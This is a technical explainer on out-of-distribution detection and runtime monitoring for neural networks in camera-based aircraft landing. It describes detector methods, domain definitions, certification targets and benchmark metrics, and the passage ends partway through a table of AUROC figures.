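# Out-of-distribution detection for neural networks in aerospace and other safety-critical engineering: methods, evaluation and failures

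## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and why would an aircraft need one?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that raises an alarm when a neural network in operation receives an input that looks unlike its training data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Such networks tend to do well on inputs similar to those examples but can fail on others, often with no outward sign. These failures can endanger an aircraft, and testing before certification cannot cover every combination of weather, light, terrain and camera fault. Aerospace engineers therefore want a detector on board to flag unfamiliar inputs during flight.

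### A network that finds the runway

Camera-based landing is a good example because researchers have published data and networks for it. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A first network draws a box around the runway in the camera image. A second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box. A third stage, which can be ordinary geometry, works out where the aircraft is. The corners have known coordinates on the ground, so the program searches for the position and orientation from which they would appear where the second stage put them.

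From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels in locating a corner can shift the aircraft's computed position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach track (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*).

A neural network learns to find runways from example images rather than from a description written by an engineer. For each image, the training procedure compares the box the network draws around the runway with the correct one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many thousands of times. Bougacha and colleagues assembled about 110,000 synthetic training images of runways at 260 airports, rendered by three virtual globes and two flight simulators. The network learns whatever regularities in the examples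 reduce the error, and some of these have little to do with runways. A detector the team trained only on images from X-Plane, one of the simulators, did well on new X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. They attributed this to overfitting to X-Plane's runway models and textures.

### Why the network can be confidently wrong

Most networks attach a confidence score to each output, and the obvious safeguard is to distrust low scores. Unfortunately the score can be high when the answer is wrong. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that for one very common family of classifiers this follows from the mathematics. These networks are piecewise linear: they divide the space of inputs into regions, and within each region the raw score for every class is a linear function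 of the input. Start from an input *x* and scale it up by a factor α. Beyond some point the path stays in a single region, where the score for class *k* is

$$z_k = \alpha\,(w_k \cdot x) + b_k$$

and the gap between the highest score and the rest therefore grows in proportion to α, barring exact ties. The network converts scores to confidences with the softmax formula,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

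so the confidence of the leading class approaches 1 as the gap widens. Far enough from the data, in other words, the network is almost certain of something. Camera images cannot go infinitely far, since pixel values have limits, so the result is a warning about the architecture and not a model of a foggy approach. But the practical problem has outlasted the networks of 2018. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, still takes confident but incorrect predictions under changed conditions as its starting point.

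Training a network to estimate its own uncertainty helps, but not on all data. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built a network that predicts the position of each runway corner and the expected error in that position. On their runway images, the expected errors matched the real ones well. They warn that this holds only on data where the network generalises, and that elsewhere the aircraft could be "confidently misguided". The network computes the corner and its error estimate from the same internal description of the image, so whatever spoils one may well spoil the other.

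### Three domains that do not coincide

Part of the difficulty in discussing all this is that "the inputs the system can handle" has at least three meanings.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, specify one for runway detection. It requires clear daylight with no fog or rain, a fully visible runway with standard markings, and an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4° to either side and between 2.2° and 3.8° vertically, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. Teams set these limits differently. Bougacha and colleagues allow only 3° to either side but 1.8° to 5.2° vertically, so an aircraft 3.5° off to the side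 is within the first ODD's sideways limit but outside the second's.

The training distribution is the source of the training examples. Inputs drawn from it are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. Ideally the examples would match the operational design domain (ODD), but Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in an earlier public runway dataset lay inside their approach cone, and they discarded the rest before training.

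This domain also has no sharp boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The step at which the photographs became out-of-distribution is a matter of judgement. Guérin and colleagues argue that only the training images are in-distribution beyond dispute.

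The third domain, the model scope, is the one that matters most for safety. Guérin and colleagues define it as the set of inputs on which a particular network is correct:

$$D_f = \{\,x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\,\}$$

where *f*(*x*) is the network's output and Ω(*x*) the true answer. Two networks trained on identical images will generally have different scopes. For a runway box, "correct" also needs a tolerance. Dario and colleagues require the area shared by the predicted and true boxes to be at least 70% of the area they cover together. Nobody can map the scope in advance, because that would take the right answer for every possible image.

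Images of runways in fog show how far apart these domains can be. Dario and colleagues' ODD excludes fog and their training images contain none, yet their network still got about 71% of test images right with heavy artificial fog added, compared with 80% without it. Many foggy images are therefore outside the ODD and the training distribution but inside the model scope.

The same network can also fail on an ordinary image taken in clear daylight from well inside the cone. By that fairly strict overlap test, it failed on roughly a fifth of the uncorrupted test images taken inside the cone. Some of those images may have been unusual in ways the cone does not capture, but many looked much like the training data.

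Finally, an aircraft may approach from outside the permitted angles. Bougacha and colleagues trained a runway detector to find only runways for which the aircraft was inside the cone, but it still found 4,632 of 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was just outside. An engineer would want an alarm here even when the bounding box is correct, because the system's safety evidence covers only the ODD.

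The remedy also depends on why an input falls outside the model scope. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a car's traffic-sign reader. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, and the car should not be relying on the reader there at all. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but appears in too few training images, so more data is needed. A third sign may be in the data but still go unlearned because of how the developers set up the training, and more images may not fix that.

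### Covariate and semantic shift

Unfamiliar inputs come in two broad kinds. In a covariate shift, the look of the inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same (*p*(*x*) changes and *p*(*y*|*x*) does not). Night, fog, a blurred lens and a loose, vibrating camera mounting are examples. In a semantic shift, the content changes to include a kind of object that was absent from training, or a familiar object with a new attribute. For a runway detector, that might be construction vehicles parked across the threshold.

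*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a widely used survey, acknowledges that most research on OOD detection has concerned semantic shift. For a classifier, this is the easier case to reason about. If the network can answer only "cat" or "dog" and the picture shows a frog, every possible answer is wrong, so an alarm is always justified. Under covariate shift the network may still be right, as the foggy runway shows, so an alarm is not always justified. A runway detector has only one class, and much of what threatens it is weather, light and hardware. Good results on semantic shift therefore do not necessarily carry over to runway detection.

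### Network, monitor, threshold, fallback

An OOD detector is a type of runtime monitor, a component that checks a network during operation and can reject its output. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and compares the score with a threshold that engineers set beforehand. If the score is below the threshold, the landing system uses the network's output. Otherwise, the system discards the output and uses a fallback that does not depend on the rejected network, such as switching to another navigation source or breaking off the approach and going around.

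Dario and colleagues arrange several monitors in series. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude, from sensors other than the camera, with the approach cone. The second examines the image. Only then does the network run, and a third monitor inspects the network's internal values before anything downstream may use the box. They reserve the term "OOD" for checks on the input alone and call the third monitor an "out-of-model-scope" monitor. Most authors apply "OOD detection" to methods that use the network's internals and outputs as well, and that wider sense applies from here on. ("Out-of-model-scope" is no more settled. Valentin and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, use it for inputs in which the network has found too few runway-related features, whether or not its answer is correct.)

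A monitor can fail in two ways. It can miss an error, so that a false position from the network reaches the guidance system, or it can raise a false alarm and reject a correct output. A false alarm deprives the aircraft of a working landing aid, and a go-around in poor weather carries its own risks. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed errors but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

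Even a perfect detector, which flagged every out-of-distribution image and no others, would reject the foggy runway that the network had located correctly and pass the ordinary image that it had got wrong. Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge monitors by the errors they catch and stop treating the detection of unfamiliar inputs as the goal. Their argument is persuasive where labelled test data exist. Dario and colleagues nonetheless keep a separate check on the input as a precaution, because a network may be fragile wherever its training data were sparse, and they accept the resulting false alarms.

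### One in a billion

The safety target for transport aircraft is usually summarized as no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines "catastrophic" as involving multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. Under the circular, each such failure condition should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause one, however unlikely that failure is. The circular is non-binding guidance, and manufacturers may show compliance in other ways.

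The number comes from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

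To see how this requirement would apply to a monitor, suppose hypothetically that the runway network makes an error once in 10,000 flight hours that would be catastrophic if undetected. The monitor could then miss no more than one in 100,000 of those errors, even if the fallback always worked.

Conventional aviation software meets such demands largely through disciplined development. Under DO-178, the industry standard, developers trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, so that nothing is missing or unnecessary (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023, *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*). A neural network's code is short and generic, and its learned weights determine what it does. No one can point to the weight that implements "find the runway in low sun". The FAA accepts in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that "those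 links are broken" between requirements and code in learned systems.

More testing does not fix these problems, because there are far too many possible images to try, and the current version of the standard, DO-178C, already states that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. A monitor protects the aircraft in a different way, by checking the inputs that arrive in flight. Some monitors can be assured with the established methods. For example, a check that the aircraft is inside the approach cone consists of a few rules that an engineer can trace and verify. But an OOD detector usually determines what counts as familiar from the same training data as the network, so it has some of the same assurance problems.

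## How do the detectors work?

Every OOD detector needs some record of what is familiar. Before deployment, engineers run ordinary images through the system and store a summary of the results, which may be as small as a single threshold or as large as a library of examples. In flight, the detector uses this summary to give each new image *x* a score *s*(*x*), which should be higher for less familiar images. (Many papers flip the sign, so that high means familiar.)

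Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary held-out images pass. They can do this without any unfamiliar images, but an aircraft would need far fewer false alarms. At ten images per second, a detector that rejects 5% of ordinary images raises a false alarm every two seconds on average.

Researchers developed most of the standard methods for image classifiers between 2016 and 2022. These methods are old by the standards of the field but still in use. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) list six of them as the common scores: softmax confidence, ODIN, energy, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and virtual-logit matching. They build their own detector on one of the six.

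It helps to know how a classifier ends. Most of its layers turn the image into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, the features *h*(*x*), which are the network's internal description of the image. The last layer then computes one raw score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

The softmax formula converts the logits into confidences *p*ₖ that add up to 1. A detector can use the confidences, the logits, the features or the image itself, and this choice largely determines how much computation the detector needs and where it can be used.

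### Scores from the network's output

The simplest detector uses the network's own confidence in its answer. *Maximum softmax probability*, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced as a starting point for others to beat, is

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

Confidence can still rank images because it tends to be somewhat higher on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Networks can be confidently wrong, however, and the paper warns that the probability is misleading when taken at face value. Only the threshold has to be computed beforehand. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) think the whole approach is misconceived, but in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* they describe this score as still highly competitive.

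The *energy score* uses the logits before softmax has rescaled them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

where the temperature *T* is normally 1. Higher energy means less familiar.

Suppose a network with three classes gives one image the logits (8, 2, 1) and another the logits (3, −3, −4). In both cases the leading logit is 6 ahead of the second and 7 ahead of the third. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the top confidence is the same for both images:

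$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-6} + e^{-7}} \approx 0.997$$

The log-sum-exp, which is the energy with its sign reversed, is about 8.0 for the first image and 3.0 for the second. A threshold at 5 would accept the first and reject the second, while no threshold on the softmax score could separate them. In general,

$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

so the softmax score subtracts the overall level of the logits, and that level is often informative. Liu and colleagues give a real pair of images: a photograph of the kind the network was trained on and a house number from a different dataset. The confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, but the log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11.

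Liu and colleagues argue that familiar images have larger logits because training pushes up the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum. This is only a tendency, because adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the softmax nor the training loss. They also offer a version that enforces the gap by retraining the network with a collection of outlier images and penalizing it whenever an outlier's energy is too low or an ordinary image's is too high. A more recent detector, *TriScore* (2026), keeps the energy formula but first subtracts each class's average logit on ordinary images, because some classes get high logits on almost every image.

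Two other methods modify the network's calculation before taking a score.

ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first runs the image through the network. It then works backwards through the layers to find which way to nudge each pixel to raise the top confidence, and shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in that direction:

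$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\right)$$

The nudged image goes through the network again, and the new top confidence is the score (low means unfamiliar). The nudge tends to raise confidence more on familiar images. ODIN also divides the logits by a large temperature *T*, such as 1,000, before applying softmax. Liang and colleagues chose *T* and the nudge size ε using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset they planned to test on. An engineer preparing for unknown conditions doesn't have such images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses ε without them.

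Sun, Guo and Li (2021) noticed that unfamiliar images often drive a few features to unusually large values, which inflate the logits. Their method, ReAct, needs less computation. It caps every feature at a constant, typically the 90th percentile of the values on ordinary images, then recomputes the logits and takes the energy score. The cap reduced the accuracy of their ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, from 75.1% to 73.8%, but the system can still use the uncapped logits to classify the image.

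Softmax and energy scores do not carry over well to a runway detector. Object detectors give each box a class score, so an engineer can compute softmax or energy for each box. But if "runway" is the only class and the confidence comes from a single logit *z*, the log-sum-exp in the energy score equals *z*. The confidence also increases with *z*, so the two scores rank the boxes identically and energy loses its advantage. A network that outputs corner positions is a regression network, which predicts quantities instead of classes, so it has no logits to score.

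### Distances between features

A second approach asks whether the internal description of the image resembles the descriptions of training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise the training features with an average for each class and one covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together around those averages:

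$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

Here *N*ᶜ is the number of training images in class *c* and *N* is the total. For a new image, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class average and keeps the smallest:

$$s(x) = \min_c \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

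The inverse covariance scales each departure relative to the usual variation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 3 on ordinary images and another, unrelated feature has a standard deviation of 0.5. An image 3 units off on the first feature alone scores 1, while an image 3 units off on the second alone scores 36.

The justification is that if the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape, the best classifier has exactly the softmax form, so a network trained with softmax may produce such clouds. This does not strictly follow. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of their own networks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and the classes failed a standard test for Gaussian shape. The distance can still be a useful score when the features are not Gaussian. The 2018 version also added up distances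 from several layers, with weights fitted on validation examples, and could slightly adjust the pixels as ODIN does.

Sun, Ming and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and store the training features themselves. They first scale every feature vector to length 1, giving ĥ(*x*). For a new image, the detector finds the *k*-th closest stored vector and uses the distance to it as the score:

$$s(x) = \lVert \hat{h}(x) - \hat{h}_{(k)} \rVert$$

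A short distance means that at least *k* training images lie nearby, so the score roughly measures how densely the training data fill that part of the space. The scaling is essential because familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors. Without it, two familiar images can be further apart than a familiar and an unfamiliar one.

The library can be large. A vector of 2,048 features takes about 8 kilobytes, so storing one for each of the roughly 110,000 training images in LARD 2.0 would take about 0.9 gigabytes. In tests on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a random 1% of the library worked about as well as the full library, provided that *k* was reduced in proportion, from 1,000 to 10.

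*Virtual-logit matching*, or ViM (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), combines features with logits because a network's last layer discards information. If that layer turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, many different feature vectors give exactly the same logits, so an image can be unusual in ways that don't affect the output.

Before deployment, ViM shifts the origin of the feature space so that the constants *b*ₖ drop out, and finds the directions that capture most of the training features. *In or Out?* (2023) follows the usual choice of 1,000 directions for a network with 2,048 features or more. In flight, the detector removes everything that lies along those directions. The length of what remains, ‖*r*(*x*)‖, measures how far the image departs from the usual patterns. ViM multiplies this by a constant α, which makes it about as large on average as the top logit of a training image, and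 treats the result as the logit of an extra class, "unfamiliar". The softmax probability of that class is the score. It ranks images in the same order as

$$\alpha\,\lVert r(x) \rVert - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

which is the scaled residual plus the energy. The residual can also serve as a score by itself, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sets out both versions.

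Wang and colleagues' observation applies even more strongly to a runway network, because its last layer reduces the features to a few numbers per box and discards all other directions in feature space.

Feature distances suit regression better than output scores do, because a network has features whether it predicts classes or continuous values. Without classes, the Mahalanobis detector uses one average of the training features instead of one per class, the nearest-neighbour detector needs no change, and ViM loses its energy term but keeps the residual. These adaptations follow from the formulas, which don't show how well the detectors would work on corner positions.

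### From whole images to boxes

Out-of-distribution detection is harder for object detection than for classification because one image can contain both a familiar runway and an unfamiliar truck. Dario and colleagues note that most out-of-distribution detectors were built for classification and very few for object detection. Two exceptions are VOS, which retrains the network with artificial outliers, and SAFE, which trains a small additional network on the original network's features without changing the original.

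PLUM, by Lee, Park and Kang, adapts the Mahalanobis distance and needs no retraining or second pass through the network. It averages the features inside each box and scales the result to length 1. It takes these features from just before the layers that specialise in the known classes, because those layers are not trained to preserve what makes an unknown object different. The covariance matrix of the 2,048 features is hard to estimate, and the estimate has no inverse if there are fewer examples than features, so PLUM blends it with a simple matrix that treats all directions alike.

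The more original step comes after the distance. Small boxes and boxes cut off by the image border give different distances from large, complete ones, even when they contain perfectly familiar objects. In a simple example with small and large boxes, a single threshold flagged none of the unfamiliar objects in large boxes. PLUM therefore sorts boxes into four sizes, and by whether they touch the border, and compares each new box only with familiar boxes in the same group. If *n* reference boxes have familiarity scores *r*₁ to *r*ₙ and the new box *b* has familiarity *S*(*b*), its rank is

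$$u(b) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : r_i \le S(b)\}}{n+1}$$

and the detector raises an alarm when *u* is below a chosen level, such as 0.05. In one of their images, the network labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. Its rank was 0.002, while a real horse received 0.92.

PLUM's published tests cover everyday objects and road scenes, but the size problem should matter even more for landing, where the runway grows from a tiny part of the image to most of it. The four size groups would need adjusting because the smallest includes every box less than about 112 pixels across, which would cover much of an approach. However, PLUM also fits a line within each group to correct for the remaining effect of size.

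If the network misses the runway and draws no box, none of these scores can be computed. The landing system would have to treat the missing box as a fault or rely on a check of the whole image.

### Box monitors

The "boxes" in a box monitor are ranges of the network's internal values, not the boxes drawn around runways. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) borrowed the idea from program analysis, where engineers track the range of values each variable can take.

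To build a box-based monitor, engineers run the training images through the network and record the neuron values at a chosen layer, usually near the output. They keep only the images that the network classifies correctly. For each class, they group similar recordings and store the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each group. These ranges define a box for each group. In flight, the monitor takes the class the network predicts for a new image and checks whether the image's neuron values fall inside any of that class's boxes. If they don't, it raises an alarm.

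Their small worked example has two neurons. Five training inputs of one class gave the first neuron values between 0 and 0.04 and the second values between 0.27 and 0.39, so those two ranges form the box for that class. If the network assigns a new input to this class, values of (0.03, 0.35) would pass, but (0.03, 0.45) would trigger an alarm because the second value is too high. An input inside the other class's box, which covers 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and 0.45 to 0.51 for the second, also triggers an alarm if the network has assigned it to the first class.

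The monitor never rejects an example used to build it, but new ordinary images can fall just outside its ranges. Engineers therefore often widen the ranges, and *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) includes such a buffer in its definition of the monitor. Widening reduces false alarms but admits more unfamiliar inputs. A box also checks each neuron separately, so it can accept a combination of values that never occurred in training if each value is within its own range. Grouping the recordings into several smaller boxes reduces this problem.

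Box monitors are attractive for aviation because the program makes only two comparisons per neuron, and an engineer can trace and verify all of them. But the ranges are harder to interpret. Dario and colleagues call rules on internal values "opaque and uninformative" from the viewpoint of system safety.

They nonetheless chose a box monitor for the last stage of their runway experiment. It uses the values just before the output of YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, and they built it only from detections that matched real runways. The method needs little change for regression. Engineers would drop the classes and keep the training examples whose error was within a tolerance.

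### Checks on the image itself

Some detectors ignore the network altogether. In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues compute four statistics for each image:

- brightness
- saturation, or how vivid the colours are
- entropy, or how varied the pixel values are
- the amount of edges

The method fits a beta distribution to each of four statistics over the training images and sets cutoffs at the extremes, for instance at 1%. An image triggers an alarm if any of its four statistics is out of range.

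The false alarms add up across the checks. If each rejects 2% of ordinary images, the four together reject between 2% and 8%, and close to 8% if the statistics are unrelated. These checks can catch glare, blur and sensor noise, but a truck on the runway barely changes any of the four statistics.

An *autoencoder* can in principle notice more. It is a second network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Engineers train it on ordinary images only, so it should rebuild familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error,

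$$s(x) = \lVert x - \mathrm{decode}(\mathrm{encode}(x)) \rVert^2$$

or else a distance computed on the codes. The difficulty lies in choosing the size of the code. Too short, and the autoencoder blurs even ordinary runways; too long, and it can copy almost anything.

*Density models* estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution, which sounds like the ideal answer. One kind, the normalizing flow, transforms the image *x* step by step into simple random noise *g*(*x*) through operations that can all be reversed. The probability of the image then follows from the known density *q* of the noise and a correction for how much the transformation stretches space:

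$$\log p(x) = \log q\big(g(x)\big) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x} \right|$$

The detector raises an alarm when log *p*(*x*) is low. Li and colleagues note that models that estimate *p*(*x*) have often rated unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. Liu and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to use energy instead.

Input checks work equally well with a classifier, an object detector or a regression network, even if the supplier gives no access to the network's internals. However, they raise false alarms on some images that the network handles correctly, such as the foggy runways.

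### Disagreement between networks

An *ensemble* is several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. They should agree where the training data settle the answer, and may disagree elsewhere. For a classifier, a common score compares the uncertainty of the averaged prediction with the average uncertainty of the *M* members:

$$s(x) = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

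The result is zero when all members give the same probabilities, even if no class gets a high probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge.

Ensembles are among the most natural detectors for regression because the spread of their predictions can be the score. For example, five networks might place a runway corner at horizontal pixel positions 412, 413, 412, 411 and 412 in one image, and at 398, 421, 405, 430 and 411 in another. The averages are nearly equal, at 412 and 413, but the standard deviations are about 0.6 and 11 pixels. The second result should trigger an alarm, because the position computed from the corners is so sensitive to where they are placed. For object detection, the program must first work out which boxes from different networks refer to the same object.

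*Monte Carlo dropout* imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Engineers normally disable it after training, but here they leave it on, run each image through the network many times, and use the spread of the answers as the score. Henzinger and colleagues point out that adding dropout requires access to the network's structure. The result is also random, so the same image could trigger an alarm on one run and pass on the next unless engineers fix the random choices in advance.

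The members of an ensemble learn from the same data, so they may make the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that a prediction is correct than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

### Pretrained vision-language models

A newer option is to borrow a large model trained on far more varied data. CLIP, from OpenAI, learned from pictures and their captions to give an image and a matching text similar lists of numbers. A detector called maximum concept matching uses this directly. *In or Out?* describes it as a softmax over the cosine similarities between the image's list *v* and the list *t*ₖ for each class name:

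$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k \frac{e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v,\,t_j)}}$$

A detector built on a vision-language model needs no training on the task, only the names of the classes. Engineers can compute the text embeddings of those names before flight, so each image needs only one pass through the image encoder.

This method also fails when there is only one class, because a softmax over the single word "runway" always gives 1, whatever the picture. Engineers would have to supply alternatives, such as "a motorway" or "a runway covered in snow", which means thinking of the unfamiliar cases in advance.

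For object detection, Lee, Park and Kang describe querying large pretrained models during operation as a separate line of research. They claim the best results only among methods that don't use such models, so it is unclear whether using them gives better results. The size of these models is a disadvantage on an aircraft. Even the smaller CLIP image models have tens of millions of weights, while YOLOv5-n has about two million, so the monitor would be much larger than the network it monitors.

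### Access and computing cost on board

A team that buys its network from a supplier may see only the outputs. A team with more access can also read the network's internal values, and a team that controls training can change the network itself.

| Method | What it needs from the network | Extra work per image | Object detection | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, energy | Confidences or logits | Almost none | Per box; the two coincide for a single logit | No |
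| ODIN | Gradients | One backward and one more forward pass | Possible with class scores, but costly | No |
| ReAct | Features and last layer | Last layer again | Per box, with class scores | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | Matrix multiplication | Yes, with features taken from each box | Yes, with a single average |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | Search of stored examples | Yes, with features taken from each box | Yes |
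| ViM | Features and last layer | About one more last layer | Per box, with class scores | Residual only |
| Box monitor | Values at one layer | Two comparisons per neuron for each box | Yes | Yes |
| Image statistics | Nothing | Small | Whole image | Yes |
| Autoencoder, density model | Nothing | A second network | Whole image | Yes |
| Ensemble | Control of training | One pass per extra member | Yes, after matching boxes | Yes |
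| Monte Carlo dropout | Ability to add dropout | Many passes | Yes, after matching boxes | Yes |
| Vision-language model | Nothing | A large second network | Whole image or each box | Yes, as a check on the image |

Sun, Ming and colleagues timed several of these detectors on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes. Each image took 7.04 milliseconds with the softmax score, the energy score or nearest neighbours over 1% of the library, 10.31 with nearest neighbours over the full library, and 35.83 with the Mahalanobis distance. They list ODIN at 7.05 milliseconds, which almost certainly excludes its additional passes.

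The Mahalanobis distance adds little computation when there is only one class, as in runway detection. With 2,048 features, it takes about four million multiplications, compared with roughly four billion for the ResNet-50 itself. Ensembles need a lot of computation even with few classes. Five ResNet-50s run one after another would take about 35 milliseconds, and Monte Carlo dropout with 20 runs would take about 140 milliseconds.

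Much avionics software has to finish within a fixed time slot on every run, so average time is also the wrong measure for it. In *A TinyML-enabled approach to embed Machine Learning in Avionics Control Systems*, Iqbal (2024) placed a small detector after each layer of a network, so that processing stops as soon as one of them flags the image as unfamiliar. One version scores an image by comparing the density of training examples around it with the density around its neighbours. The thesis also describes a test set-up in which a laptop sends images one at a time to an Arduino, a cheap microcontroller board.

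Stopping early saves energy and flags unfamiliar images sooner. But a familiar image passes through every layer and every detector, which increases the worst-case time, and engineers must reserve enough computing capacity for that worst case.

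## How are detectors scored, and do good scores mean a safer system?

Researchers usually test an OOD detector on two sets of images. The familiar images are held-out examples from the network's training dataset. The OOD images come from a different dataset, chosen to contain none of the network's classes. The detector scores every image, and the researchers measure how well the scores separate the two sets. The result usually doesn't depend on whether the network classified any of the images correctly.

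### AUROC and FPR95

Most papers report two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{OOD}}) > s(x_{\text{ID}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(x_{\text{OOD}}) = s(x_{\text{ID}})\big)$$

Suppose four familiar images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three OOD images score 4, 5 and 7. There are 12 ways to pair a familiar image with an OOD image, and the OOD image has the higher score in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%.

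FPR95 looks at a single threshold τ, the one that accepts 95% of familiar images, and gives the share of OOD images that the detector also accepts:

$$\mathrm{FPR95} = P\big(s(x_{\text{OOD}}) \le \tau\big), \quad \text{where } P\big(s(x_{\text{ID}}) \le \tau\big) = 0.95$$

FPR@95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and lower is better. When "familiar" is the positive result, it is the share of OOD images accepted as familiar when the detector accepts 95% of familiar images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) makes "OOD" the positive result instead, so its FPR@95 is the share of familiar images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. A reader comparing figures from two papers has to check which definition each one uses.

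Two detectors with the same AUROC can accept very different shares of OOD images. If a detector scores 90% of OOD images above every familiar image and the other 10% below every familiar image, its AUROC is 90% and its FPR95 is 10%. If another detector scores every OOD image just above 90% of the familiar ones, its AUROC is also 90%, but its FPR95 is 100%, because the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts every OOD image.

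FPR95 is the more useful measure for an engineer, although an aircraft would need a threshold that raises fewer false alarms. At ten images per second, a detector would have to accept 99.997% of familiar images to raise only one false alarm an hour. Few papers report how many OOD images their detectors would catch at that threshold.

### The benchmarks and their flaws

OpenOOD v1.5 is a common benchmark for detectors on image classifiers. Its largest test uses 45,000 ImageNet images as the familiar data. The "near" OOD group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images in 980 other classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The "far" group contains photographs of plants and animals, textures, and a varied set called OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues assigned datasets to the two groups by how difficult they were for existing detectors, so "near" here mostly means hard to detect.

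These are some of their AUROC figures, in per cent, for detectors described in the previous section. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
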